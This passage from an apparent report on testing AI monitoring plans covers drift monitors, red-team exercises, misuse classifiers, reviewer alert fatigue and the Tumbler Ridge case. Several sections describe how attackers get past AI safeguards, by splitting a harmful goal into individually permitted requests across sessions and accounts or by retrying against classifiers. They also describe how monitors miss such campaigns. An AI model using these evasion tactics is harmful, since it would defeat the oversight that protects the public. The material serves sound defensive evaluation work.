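*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of a pre-launch test. The researchers compared monitors for models that make predictions from tables of data, using 14 datasets with known shifts. In seven, the shift lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, so a good monitor should raise an alarm. It should not in the other seven, where accuracy fell by less or rose. The researchers set every monitor to a false alarm rate of 5% when nothing had changed.

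The next table shows average results for three monitors. Relative Mahalanobis distance measures how far new cases lie from the training data. CALD, the researchers' own method, briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on new cases while staying correct on old ones. This is easier when the new cases are unlike the old ones.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
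|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| CALD, better of two versions | 95% | 43% |

A plan that reported only MMD's 94% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate would be misleading, because MMD also raises alarms for most harmless shifts. Suppose a hospital has two harmful shifts and ten harmless ones in a year. MMD would raise about 1.9 alarms for the harmful shifts and 8.3 for the harmless ones, so only about 18% of its alarms would be for harmful shifts, compared with about 31% for CALD. CALD's figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose one of its settings using data that included the known shifts.

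Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this type can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. Accuracy changes only when the kinds of cases the model gets wrong become more or less common, but the monitor responds to any change in the mix of cases. If the diagnostic model makes mistakes only on blurred scans, an influx of younger patients with sharp scans could trigger an alarm even though the model works as well as before.

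A hospital could run a similar test in five steps:

1. Collect labelled scans that the model has not trained on, and set some aside as the reference sample.
2. List changes that might do harm, such as blur, and changes that probably won't, such as a wider black border. Prepare each at several severities.
3. Run the model on the altered scans and use the labels to decide which changes are harmful. Set the limit in advance, for example a fall in sensitivity of three percentage points.
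4. For each change, draw 200 random samples of the size the monitor will use after launch, and count how many raise an alarm. Do the same with unaltered scans.
5. Report every severity separately, with harmful and harmless changes in the same table.

The labels are only for sorting the changes, so the monitor must not use them. Testers still need enough diseased patients to measure sensitivity, as in the earlier calculations. The results for the diagnostic model might look like this, with invented figures and samples of 1,000 scans:

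| Change | Severity | Model's sensitivity | Should there be an alarm? | Representation monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.90 | No | 5% | 5% |
| Wider black border | Mild | 0.90 | No | 40% | 5% |
| Wider black border | Strong | 0.90 | No | 98% | 6% |
| Blur | Mild | 0.89 | No | 45% | 10% |
| Blur | Medium | 0.85 | Yes | 90% | 35% |
| Blur | Strong | 0.75 | Yes | 100% | 85% |

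Neither monitor is good enough alone. The representation monitor detects the harmful blur but also responds to a harmless border, and the output monitor misses medium blur about two-thirds of the time.

The hospital can still use both monitors if it responds differently to their alarms. Badea and colleagues recommend that when only the representation monitor raises an alarm, staff should check things like scanner settings and image processing. Before recalibrating or withdrawing the model, staff should look for further evidence, such as a change in the outputs or a decline in accuracy once labels arrive. A false alarm about a black border might then take up an hour of an engineer's time, but the hospital would keep a model that still works.

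As with replayed incidents, the team should save some changes, such as rotation or a real scanner change from the hospital's archive, for a final test. Koch and colleagues also recommend trying a monitor on records of past data shifts before using it on live data.

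## Simulating misuse by users and attackers

People who misuse an AI system choose what to ask, see whether it works and try something else if it doesn't. They react to safeguards, whereas a blurred hospital scan doesn't get harder to recognise because a monitor is checking for blur. A fixed set of test cases therefore can't fully measure how well a plan detects misuse. Testers also need people to pursue a harmful goal, without telling the staff who should notice them that it is a test.

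Suppose people ask the chat assistant for ten kinds of malicious code. The safety classifier flags 95% of the requests for nine of them, but only 20% of the requests for the tenth. If all ten are equally common, the detection rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

The average gives all ten kinds of code equal weight, which would suit a software fault that produced them equally often, but people can change how often each kind is requested. Someone whose request fails may ask for another kind, and someone who succeeds may tell others. As the tenth kind makes up more of the requests, the overall detection rate falls towards 20%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. A reviewer should therefore look at the lowest detection rate for any one kind as well as the average.

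Attackers can also keep trying. If safeguards block 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. But a person who continues until one succeeds will have made 99 failed attempts on average. If a monitor raised an alert on only one in ten of those, staff would have about ten alerts for the same person. A monitor can therefore detect an attacker whom the safeguards failed to block, so testers should score detection and blocking separately.

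### Planning a red-team exercise

A red team is a group of people who play the attacker with the operator's permission. For the chat assistant, an exercise could have six steps:

1. Choose severe kinds of misuse from the failure list, and give each a goal that an outsider can verify, such as a program that copies a planted file from a dummy computer.
2. Set up test accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, so staff can't recognise the test by its accounts.
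3. Give the red team a budget for each attempt, for example 40 hours of work spread over 30 days.
4. Tell a small control group, which can stop the exercise at any time, but not the detection staff.
5. Ask other testers to do legitimate work that resembles the misuse, as a negative control.
6. For each attempt, record whether staff detected it, how long they took and what the red team had achieved by then.

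The red team must keep everything it obtains inside a closed test environment, and any victims must be invented. The results might look like this:

| Scenario | Attempts | Detected within 30 days | Median time to detection | Achieved before detection or day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code, one conversation | 10 | 9 | 4 minutes | A working program in 1 attempt |
| Malicious code, many conversations in one account | 10 | 6 | 12 days | A working program in 5 attempts |
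| Fraud by a group of accounts | 10 | 2 | More than 30 days | 2,400 messages per attempt |
| Legitimate security work | 10 | 3 (false alarms) | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Staff detected 17 of the 30 attacks (57%), but only two of the ten fraud attempts. The medians count every missed attempt as longer than 30 days. If staff took 9 and 13 days to detect the two fraud attempts they found, an average that left out missed attempts would be 11 days, even though the other eight were still running when the exercise ended.

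The last column can change how a reviewer interprets the others. Detection after 12 days might be acceptable for a scheme that needs months of preparation, but in half of these attempts the red team already had a working program by then.

### Attack simulations in computer security

Security companies have years of experience with such tests. MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, and runs simulated attacks against security products. It divides each attack into small steps, such as stealing a password or moving to another computer, and records whether the product detected each one and how precisely the alert described it.

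MITRE reports that eleven vendors took part in the 2025 evaluation. One scenario centred on cloud services, and the other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group (Trend Micro, 2025). Sophos reports that its product detected all 16 steps and all 90 sub-steps, and identified the exact technique in 86 of the 90. CrowdStrike announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives, but TechSpective (2025) cautions that almost every vendor finds a way to present the results as a win.

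Sophos's figures come from a run after changes to the product's configuration. A reviewer who sees such a score in a monitoring plan should also ask for the score from before the changes, because in a real attack the operator can't change the configuration and try again.

Detecting all 90 sub-steps of two attacks is weaker evidence than passing 90 independent tests. Ninety detections in 90 independent tests would support a detection rate above 96%, but two in two supports a rate of only about 22% with the same confidence. The share of steps detected also doesn't show whether the alarm came in time. Suppose an attacker steals the data at step 10 of a 16-step attack. A product that detects only steps 1 to 6 and one that detects only steps 11 to 16 both score 38%, but only the first can prevent the theft.

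False alarms are another difficulty. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos all blocked legitimate activity in one of the 2025 tests. MITRE dropped another test because it was too hard to tell an attacker's changes from an administrator's normal work. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, MITRE's William Booth said that some vendors in an earlier round had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. Dropping an ambiguous case may be fair when comparing products, but the chat assistant's operator can't do the same, because security professionals and criminals will both ask the assistant about the same weaknesses.

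MITRE's evaluations test products, while European financial regulators also test the people who defend a bank. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, designated financial firms must undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). In these tests, a red team attacks the firm with methods that criminals or hostile states would be likely to use. The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees the tests at the largest banks and has adopted the TIBER-EU framework as guidance for them, but only DORA and its technical standards are legally binding (ECB, 2025).

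The red team attacks live systems, and the bank's defenders don't know about the test, according to *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 · Article 26*. *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an unofficial summary of the rules, gives the timetable. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the red team reports within four weeks of its end. The defenders then have ten weeks to write their own report and go through the attack with the red team.

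Comparing the two reports can show where detection failed. If the red team entered a server on day 20 and the defenders first recorded it on day 45, the two teams can look at what happened in between. Under TIBER-EU, the few people who know about the test can also give the red team a "leg-up", or help getting past an obstacle, so that the bank can test its later defences even if the earlier ones hold. Any such help should be noted in the final score, because a real attacker would have had to find another way in.

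A 12-week test suits misuse that builds up slowly. An afternoon of harmful prompts could test the chat assistant's classifier, but not whether staff would notice a fraud that takes two months. Because the longer test is expensive, an operator could reserve it for two or three severe scenarios and use automated tests for the rest.

### Misuse classifiers in system cards

AI developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage defence against harmful cyber use. A probe, a small classifier run on the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything related to cyberattacks to a language model trained for the task, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar design for biological,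 chemical and cyber misuse. Fast classifiers pick out conversations on these topics, and a second model decides which answers to block.

To measure recall, Anthropic runs its classifiers on examples of harmful cyber activity and calculates the share they flag. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale. To measure false alarms, Anthropic took cyber-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5.

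For a related test, Anthropic sampled conversations about finding software vulnerabilities from those its monitoring probes had flagged. Such a sample can show how the later stage handles a conversation, but it excludes anything the probes missed. To measure the miss rate of both stages, an operator has to feed known cases into the first stage.

OpenAI's test set for its misuse monitor has three sources: difficult cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour OpenAI hasn't yet seen in use. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the examples. The mixture is sensible, but recall on it doesn't measure the share of real misuse the monitor catches. The set is harder than everyday misuse, which could make recall too low. It also contains few surprises, since investigators had already found the real cases and OpenAI's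 staff imagined the synthetic ones.

Some published figures don't measure recall. OpenAI reported that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. If the earlier safeguards stopped 5% of harmful requests, the new ones might stop 50%. But some of the increase could come from false alarms, and OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards can interfere with harmless use.

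False alarm rates depend just as much on which cases are tested. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that in more than 95% of sessions with Fable 5, the safeguards never diverted a request to a weaker model. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards interfered. Both can be true because most sessions don't involve advanced science questions. A plan that gives only the overall rate could hide how often a monitor blocks biologists' legitimate work.

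Even 5% is too many sessions for people to review. If each conversation is one session, the chat assistant would have up to 50,000 flagged sessions a day. Automatic blocking can work at that scale, but the operator needs a stricter rule for deciding which cases reach a person.

### Does high recall mean that misuse will be caught?

The next table shows how much the result depends on who chooses the cases. All figures are for harmful biology requests to two OpenAI models. The first two rows give results for the models without the additional safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The last row gives results from tests by SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, on versions with safeguards.

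| Test cases | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard set of severe requests, safe answers | 94% | 99.8% |
| Severe requests written to defeat earlier models, refusals | 10% | 98% |
| SecureBio's requests that a model should refuse, refusals | 66% | 83% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looked safe on the standard set but failed nine times out of ten on requests from automated attackers that had practised on earlier models. This was partly by design, because OpenAI built this second set from such attacks. The choice of attacks also makes Astra's 98% hard to interpret, because OpenAI had trained Astra to resist this kind of attack, although half of the prompts came from an attacker kept out of the training. A fairer comparison would give a new attacker the same budget against each model.

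SecureBio's test counts refusals, and SecureBio has noted that the answers a model does give vary in risk, so its lower figures don't mean that Astra gave dangerous answers to 17% of the requests. But a reviewer who saw only the 99.8% would have had no reason to ask about the difference.

SecureBio also found that Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the chat assistant gets 10,000 harmless biology questions and ten harmful ones a day. At SecureBio's rates, GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse about seven of the harmful questions and 100 of the harmless ones, while Astra would refuse about eight and 470. If every refusal raised an alert, switching to Astra would lower precision from about 6% to below 2%. Ordinary questions may cause fewer false alarms than SecureBio's, so an operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own traffic.

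Outside red teams hired by Anthropic to test Fable 5.1 found a more serious limit. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly known vulnerabilities. It never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten cases it made progress through requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, without revealing its overall goal. Four of the ten ended in a working attack, and in each of those a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts.

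Anthropic expects that weaker models could have achieved similar results unaided, so the added danger may have been small. But the case shows why recall can't answer the question. The classifier made no mistake in those ten cases according to its own policy, and none of them would lower its recall. If conversation-level monitoring is the only source of alerts, then

share of campaigns detected ≤ share with at least one conversation that the policy forbids

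where a campaign is everything one person or group does towards the same harmful goal. If only 60% of campaigns contain such a conversation, even a classifier with perfect recall will miss 40% of them.

Other red teams had less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 200 harmful or dual-use queries. Anthropic's own automated attacker had up to 400 calls per task, was told which ones the safeguards had blocked, and could return to an earlier point and try again. An automated check tested whether it had reached its goal. These are demanding tests of blocking, but they don't measure whether or how soon anyone would have noticed the attacker's account.

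### Detection across accounts and groups

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes people who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. Accounts that exceed certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. Possible consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. OpenAI does not report what share of misuse this stage catches or how quickly.

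Counting alerts per account can make up for a weak classifier. Suppose the chat assistant's operator reviews any account with at least three alerts in 30 days. If someone has ten harmful conversations and the classifier flags each with a probability of 50%, the chance of a review is

1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 95%

So the classifier doesn't always need high recall in single conversations either. But the flags may not be independent, as with repeated injections of the same fault, and the classifier could miss all ten conversations for the same reason.

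The rule affects innocent users very unequally. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who has 100 conversations a month has about a 0.02% chance of a review, while a business with 3,000 conversations in one account has a 58% chance. A security researcher whose work sets off the classifier 2% of the time has a 32% chance with just 100 conversations. The negative controls in an exercise should therefore include heavy users and professionals, as well as people who ask for recipes.

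When several accounts work together, each may trigger too few alerts to prompt a review, so testers should score detection of the whole campaign as well as of each account. Suppose the red team runs a fraud from 12 accounts, and staff find and close one of them. They have detected the fraud only if they also recognise that the other 11 belong to it. A useful measure is the share of the campaign's activity that stops within a day of the first detection. If all 12 accounts are equally active and 11 continue, that share is about 8%.

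Staff can't connect some activity because the data are missing. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models may send the requests of thousands of people through one account. They can attach an identifier for each person, which lets OpenAI act against one user without affecting the others. A test that uses only ordinary accounts wouldn't show how monitoring works for customers who leave this field empty. How long data are stored also matters. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, people who use Fable must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. If an operator deletes everything after 30 days, staff can't link a conversation in March to one in June unless they had a reason to save the first.

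Anthropic's Clio, a system from 2024, is an early example of searching across many accounts. It groups conversations by topic while protecting users' privacy. The researchers tested it on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. But a tool could score 94% and still miss every small group of conversations. To test for misuse, testers could hide 20 related conversations among 20,000 others and check whether staff find the group, then repeat this with different group sizes and subjects.

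Developers' threat reports show that real campaigns can last for months. In August 2025, Anthropic described a Chinese group that had used Claude for about nine months in operations against Vietnamese infrastructure. In November 2025, it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days mapping it while closing accounts and notifying victims. The attackers had split their work into tasks that each looked harmless, much as Trajectory Labs later did in its tests.

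Like other public incidents, these campaigns are a selected sample, so they can't provide an average time to detection, but they are useful for planning an exercise. If a real campaign lasted nine months, a two-day test can't show whether a plan would catch a similar one. Testers can shorten the wait by adding several months of simulated activity to a copy of the logs and replaying the copy to the monitors in order.

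### Deciding what counts as enough

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, proposed five steps in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after launch, and explains why the evidence and the plan together are good enough.

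The order matters because a score means little without a requirement. The chat assistant's operator might require staff to detect at least 80% of fraud campaigns before the group has sent 500 messages. In the invented exercise, staff detected only two of ten campaigns and the red team sent an average of 2,400 messages, so the plan fails regardless of its classifier's recall.

A follow-up, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, a red team measures how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses this to estimate how much misuse would result. The red team's effort is therefore part of the result. "No successful attack in 74 hours" is more informative than "no successful attack", although a determined group may spend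 far longer. The estimate of misuse is less certain than the measured effort, because it also depends on how many people will try and how easily they give up.

### Secret results and outside scrutiny

Developers have a good reason to keep some results secret, since a list of missed cases would show attackers how to avoid detection. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards. The full report, which informed the company's decision to launch, contains details that could help attackers. Readers of the summary have to trust OpenAI's judgement on whether the omitted results were good enough.

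Outside testers can reduce this problem. Four private organisations tested Astra's safeguards and could see which stage had blocked each request, so they could look for weaknesses more systematically than ordinary users can. None found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. However, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that gave help with developing attacks, and the company added countermeasures. This makes the outside result less reassuring, because the testers may have had too little time or the criteria may have been too narrow.

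MITRE publishes the results for every participating vendor, including the poor ones. Buyers can check a vendor's claim of 100% against the full results, but Forrester reports that many security professionals struggle to interpret them. In banks' threat-led tests, supervisors see results that the public doesn't. A combination of the two approaches seems best for AI services. An operator could give a regulator or an independent evaluator the full cases, including the failures, and publish the number of scenarios, who wrote them, the red team's budget, the overall detection rate and the false alarm rate. It could withhold the result for its weakest scenario until it has fixed the problem.

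Any published result should also include the classifier's version. Anthropic changed the safeguards between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to reduce false alarms, and a change like that may also let some misuse through. After such a change, the operator should repeat at least the scenarios that the old version barely passed.

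## Testing whether people act on the alerts

People have to read what the monitors flag, so the number of alerts limits how well a plan can work. Suppose ten of the chat assistant's million daily conversations are dangerous, for example because the user is planning an attack. With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers receive about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. At three minutes an alert, reading them all takes about 50 hours. If a reviewer can read alerts for six hours in a shift, the operator needs eight or nine reviewers every day of the week, which means employing about 12.

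### Matching the alerts to the staff

The operator can change the workload by moving the alert threshold. The table assumes that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of the same width, one for harmless conversations and one for dangerous ones. The last column shows what happens if the reviewers have only 20 hours a day between them, enough for 400 alerts, and read the alerts in random order.

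| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Hours to read them all | Real alerts read in 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 107 | 7.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,009 | 9.0 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 98% | 10,010 | 9.8 | 500 | 0.4 |

With 20 hours of staff time, reviewers see the most real alerts when they use the monitor with the lowest detection rate. If a plan gives a detection rate but not the number of reviewers, readers therefore can't calculate how many real alerts people will see.

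The order in which reviewers read alerts also matters. If they start with the highest scores, 400 alerts will include about 8.4 real ones. If they read alerts in order of arrival at the middle threshold, about 600 go unread each day. After a month the backlog is about 18,000, and a new alert waits more than six weeks to be read. Reviewers might instead clear the queue by spending only 71 seconds on each alert. The plan would then look fully staffed, but reviewers would make worse decisions.

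Companies' security operations centres, where analysts watch for cyberattacks, have had this problem for years. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites an estimate that a typical centre receives more than 17,000 alerts a week, over half of them false. The chat assistant would have only about 7,000 a week, but more than 99% of them would be false. *CORTEX* (2025) illustrates the danger with the breach at the US retailer Target, where alerts from security products got lost among the others. Analysts call the effect of such overload alert fatigue, and *REFINE* (2026) cites earlier research in which it made their decisions worse.

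### Why people miss rare cases

Even reviewers with enough time tend to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), the volunteers missed about four times as large a share of the tools when tools appeared in 1% of the images instead of 50%. False alarms were less common at 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) attributes much of this to people wanting stronger evidence before they report something they rarely see.

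Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

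The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists missed more in the clinic even though they believed those cases were real patients, which should have made them more careful.

An "undo" button for reviewers would be easy to add and might prevent some misses, but it may not help with difficult judgments. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell sharply when people could correct their last answer, which suggests that some misses are slips by people who have got used to answering "no". Chen and Howe point out that this remedy did not work in more difficult searches, and judging whether someone in a long conversation is planning violence is difficult.

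A rare kind of danger may be even harder to spot. In one study, players of a game searched for illegal items and found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Nine of the chat assistant's 1,009 alerts (0.9%) are real. If only one of the nine concerns a planned attack, that danger accounts for 0.1% of all alerts.

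### Two ways of testing airport screeners

Airports routinely test whether their security screeners notice rare threats. In threat image projection, software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It records whether the screener found the threat, then tells them it was artificial. Screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Under EU rules, many airports send screeners with low scores for more training.

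Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. The ratings suggest that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Screeners who learn to recognise the flaws could score well without getting better at finding bombs. Among the bags, flaws were also more common in images where the threat was easier to see, so both the flaws and the easier threats may have raised the score.

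Covert tests gave a very different result. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials cited in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015). In one attempt, a metal detector raised an alarm, but the screener who then patted the tester down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. A test of the detector alone would have counted the alarm as a success.

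The official failure rate in undercover tests of airport checkpoints is secret. In his 2015 testimony, *TSA*, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security confirmed only that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across eight airports (Roth, 2015). The head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had earlier described the agency's own testers as "super terrorists" who knew its procedures. Roth testified that his testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, so unusual skill probably doesn't explain the results. When the department repeated the tests in 2017, *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited a source who said a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

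The 88% and the 4% (three detections in 70) come from different countries and different tasks, so the gap between them does not measure how much projection overstates screeners' performance. Projection tests whether one person notices a shape on a screen, whereas the covert tests covered machines, procedures and searches by hand, and counted as failures if any of these let the item through. A monitoring plan needs covert tests of this kind as well as projection.

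### Planting test alerts

The operator can test its reviewers by planting invented dangerous conversations among the ordinary alerts. It must plant only a few at a time to measure how well the reviewers do in real work. Planting one a day would raise the share of alerts that deserve action from 0.9% to 1.0%, and at that pace it would take about two months to plant the 59 needed to support a 95% detection rate. Planting all 59 in one day would raise the share to 6.4%, and the reviewers would probably catch a higher percentage of dangerous conversations than they normally do.

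The monitor flags 90% of dangerous conversations. If reviewers recognise 88% of the planted cases when these are common but only 70% when they are rare, as in the mammogram study, a test with common cases would suggest that 79% of dangerous conversations are flagged and recognised, when the actual figure would be 63%.

An operator might want to plant many cases permanently to keep reviewers alert. Chen and Howe tested this idea with students who looked for simple shapes in artificial images. Adding extra targets increased the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The students found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with a target from those without. More false alarms may be acceptable if missing a case is much worse. But if an operator tests its reviewers with frequent planted cases,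 it has to keep planting them at that rate after launch, or the test score will no longer apply.

Planted cases are a fair test only if the reviewers don't recognise them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared thousands of covert tests by the TSA's local staff with tests by headquarters staff. At checkpoints, screeners had higher detection rates in the local tests. GAO's auditors watched local testing and saw likely reasons for this. At one airport the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint, and at another the testers used the same bag every time. Another TSA office ran its tests at several checkpoints at once and then left, because screeners who knew about a test would warn the others.

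For the chat assistant, planted conversations should therefore come from accounts of different ages, vary in length and arrive at all hours. Testers should also plant harmless conversations that look alarming, such as a novelist's questions about a murder, as negative controls. Reviewers should learn that a case was artificial only after they try to escalate it, as in the mammogram study, or at the end of the test if they missed it.

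Before launch, testers have no live alerts to mix planted ones into. If the same team already reviews alerts from another product or a limited trial, testers can plant the cases there. Otherwise the team can work through old alerts, but its members will know that nobody is in danger and that someone is watching them, so they are likely to do better than they would with live alerts.

### Models that sort the alerts

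Many operators will use a second AI model to reduce the alert load. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and Ozawa, 2026) reviews 119 publications on such systems, which filter out alerts, rank them, group those that belong to the same event, or write explanations for the analyst.

Suppose a sorting model closes 90% of the chat assistant's false alerts and 5% of the real ones. Reviewers then get about 109 alerts a day, of which 8.6 are real, and need five and a half hours instead of 50. That is better than the strictest threshold in the table, which leaves 7.4 real alerts for about the same work. But each day the model closes about 900 alerts that nobody reads, and one in 2,000 of them is real. A person who checked 50 closed alerts a day would find a real one every 40 days on average. Planting known cases before the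 sorting step is a quicker way to measure the loss.

*CORTEX* cites one system that learns from analysts' past decisions, closes harmless alerts by itself and reportedly misses few serious ones. Its miss rate may be understated if it was measured against the analysts' own decisions. If analysts missed 30% of the serious alerts in the training data, a model that copied them perfectly would miss the same 30%, but the comparison would show no misses. Planting cases that are known to be serious would reveal those misses.

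A sorting model can also become outdated even if its accuracy on old cases stays the same. *REFINE* argues that the rules for what deserves attention change over time, and that existing systems mostly apply fixed ones. The operator should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes its escalation rules. OpenAI changed its escalation rules after the case below.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response to the flag in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The system sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not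 contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Edelson, a law firm for the plaintiffs, cites the same newspaper in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* for the claim that about a dozen employees reviewed the case and some wanted to call the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). No court has yet ruled on these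 allegations.

The conversations were recorded, a monitor flagged them, and people reviewed them and banned the account within the month. But the ban only ended the person's use of that account. After the police released the person's name, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for finding banned users had missed. A plan that counts every ban as a success would have counted this one. The response has to address the harm on the failure list, so a test should score the ban separately from the decision about whether to contact the police.

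Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented an attack eight months later. The police might have found nothing they could act on. A looser rule would also lead to reports on people who aren't planning attacks. If an operator bans 2,000 accounts a year for violent content and two of the owners are planning an attack, reporting all 2,000 would expose 1,998 other people to a police inquiry.

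OpenAI has since loosened its rule, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the same account. Under its criteria, someone may pose an imminent risk even without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Some of this work had begun months before the letter. OpenAI also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of its alert thresholds. DW reported that Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

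An operator can test this kind of decision before launch with written cases. Outside experts could prepare 40 conversations, half of which warrant a report under the operator's rules, and include several that reveal no target or date. The reviewers and their managers should judge the cases separately. *REFINE* cites interviews that found disagreements between analysts and managers in security centres, and it is better to discover similar disagreements in a test than in an emergency. If the two groups disagree on 12 of the 40 cases, the rules are too vague, or one group doesn't accept them.

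### Tabletop exercises and unannounced drills

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident meet, and a facilitator reveals an invented one step by step. At each step they say whom they would call and what they would do. The exercise takes an afternoon and can cover events too dangerous to stage, such as a model giving thousands of people wrong doses of a medicine. It is good for finding gaps in authority, such as two managers who each think the other can switch off the system. But it can't show whether anyone would answer the phone at night, because everyone is already in the room.

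An unannounced drill tests that. The testers place a fault in a copy of the system or in scripted conversations, and responders learn of it only through the normal alert. As in a red-team exercise, a few people know about the drill and can end it. Anyone outside the company, such as the police, must hear at the start of the call that it is a drill. The results for the chat assistant might look like this, on a Saturday night:

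| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The fault starts: the assistant gives wrong doses. |
| 02:18 | A monitor raises an alert. |
| 03:05 | The reviewer on duty opens it. |
| 03:20 | The reviewer recognises the danger and calls the manager on call, who doesn't answer. |
| 04:10 | The reviewer reaches a deputy, who has no authority to stop the service. |
| 06:40 | The head of product wakes up and gives permission. |
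| 06:52 | An engineer switches off medical answers. |

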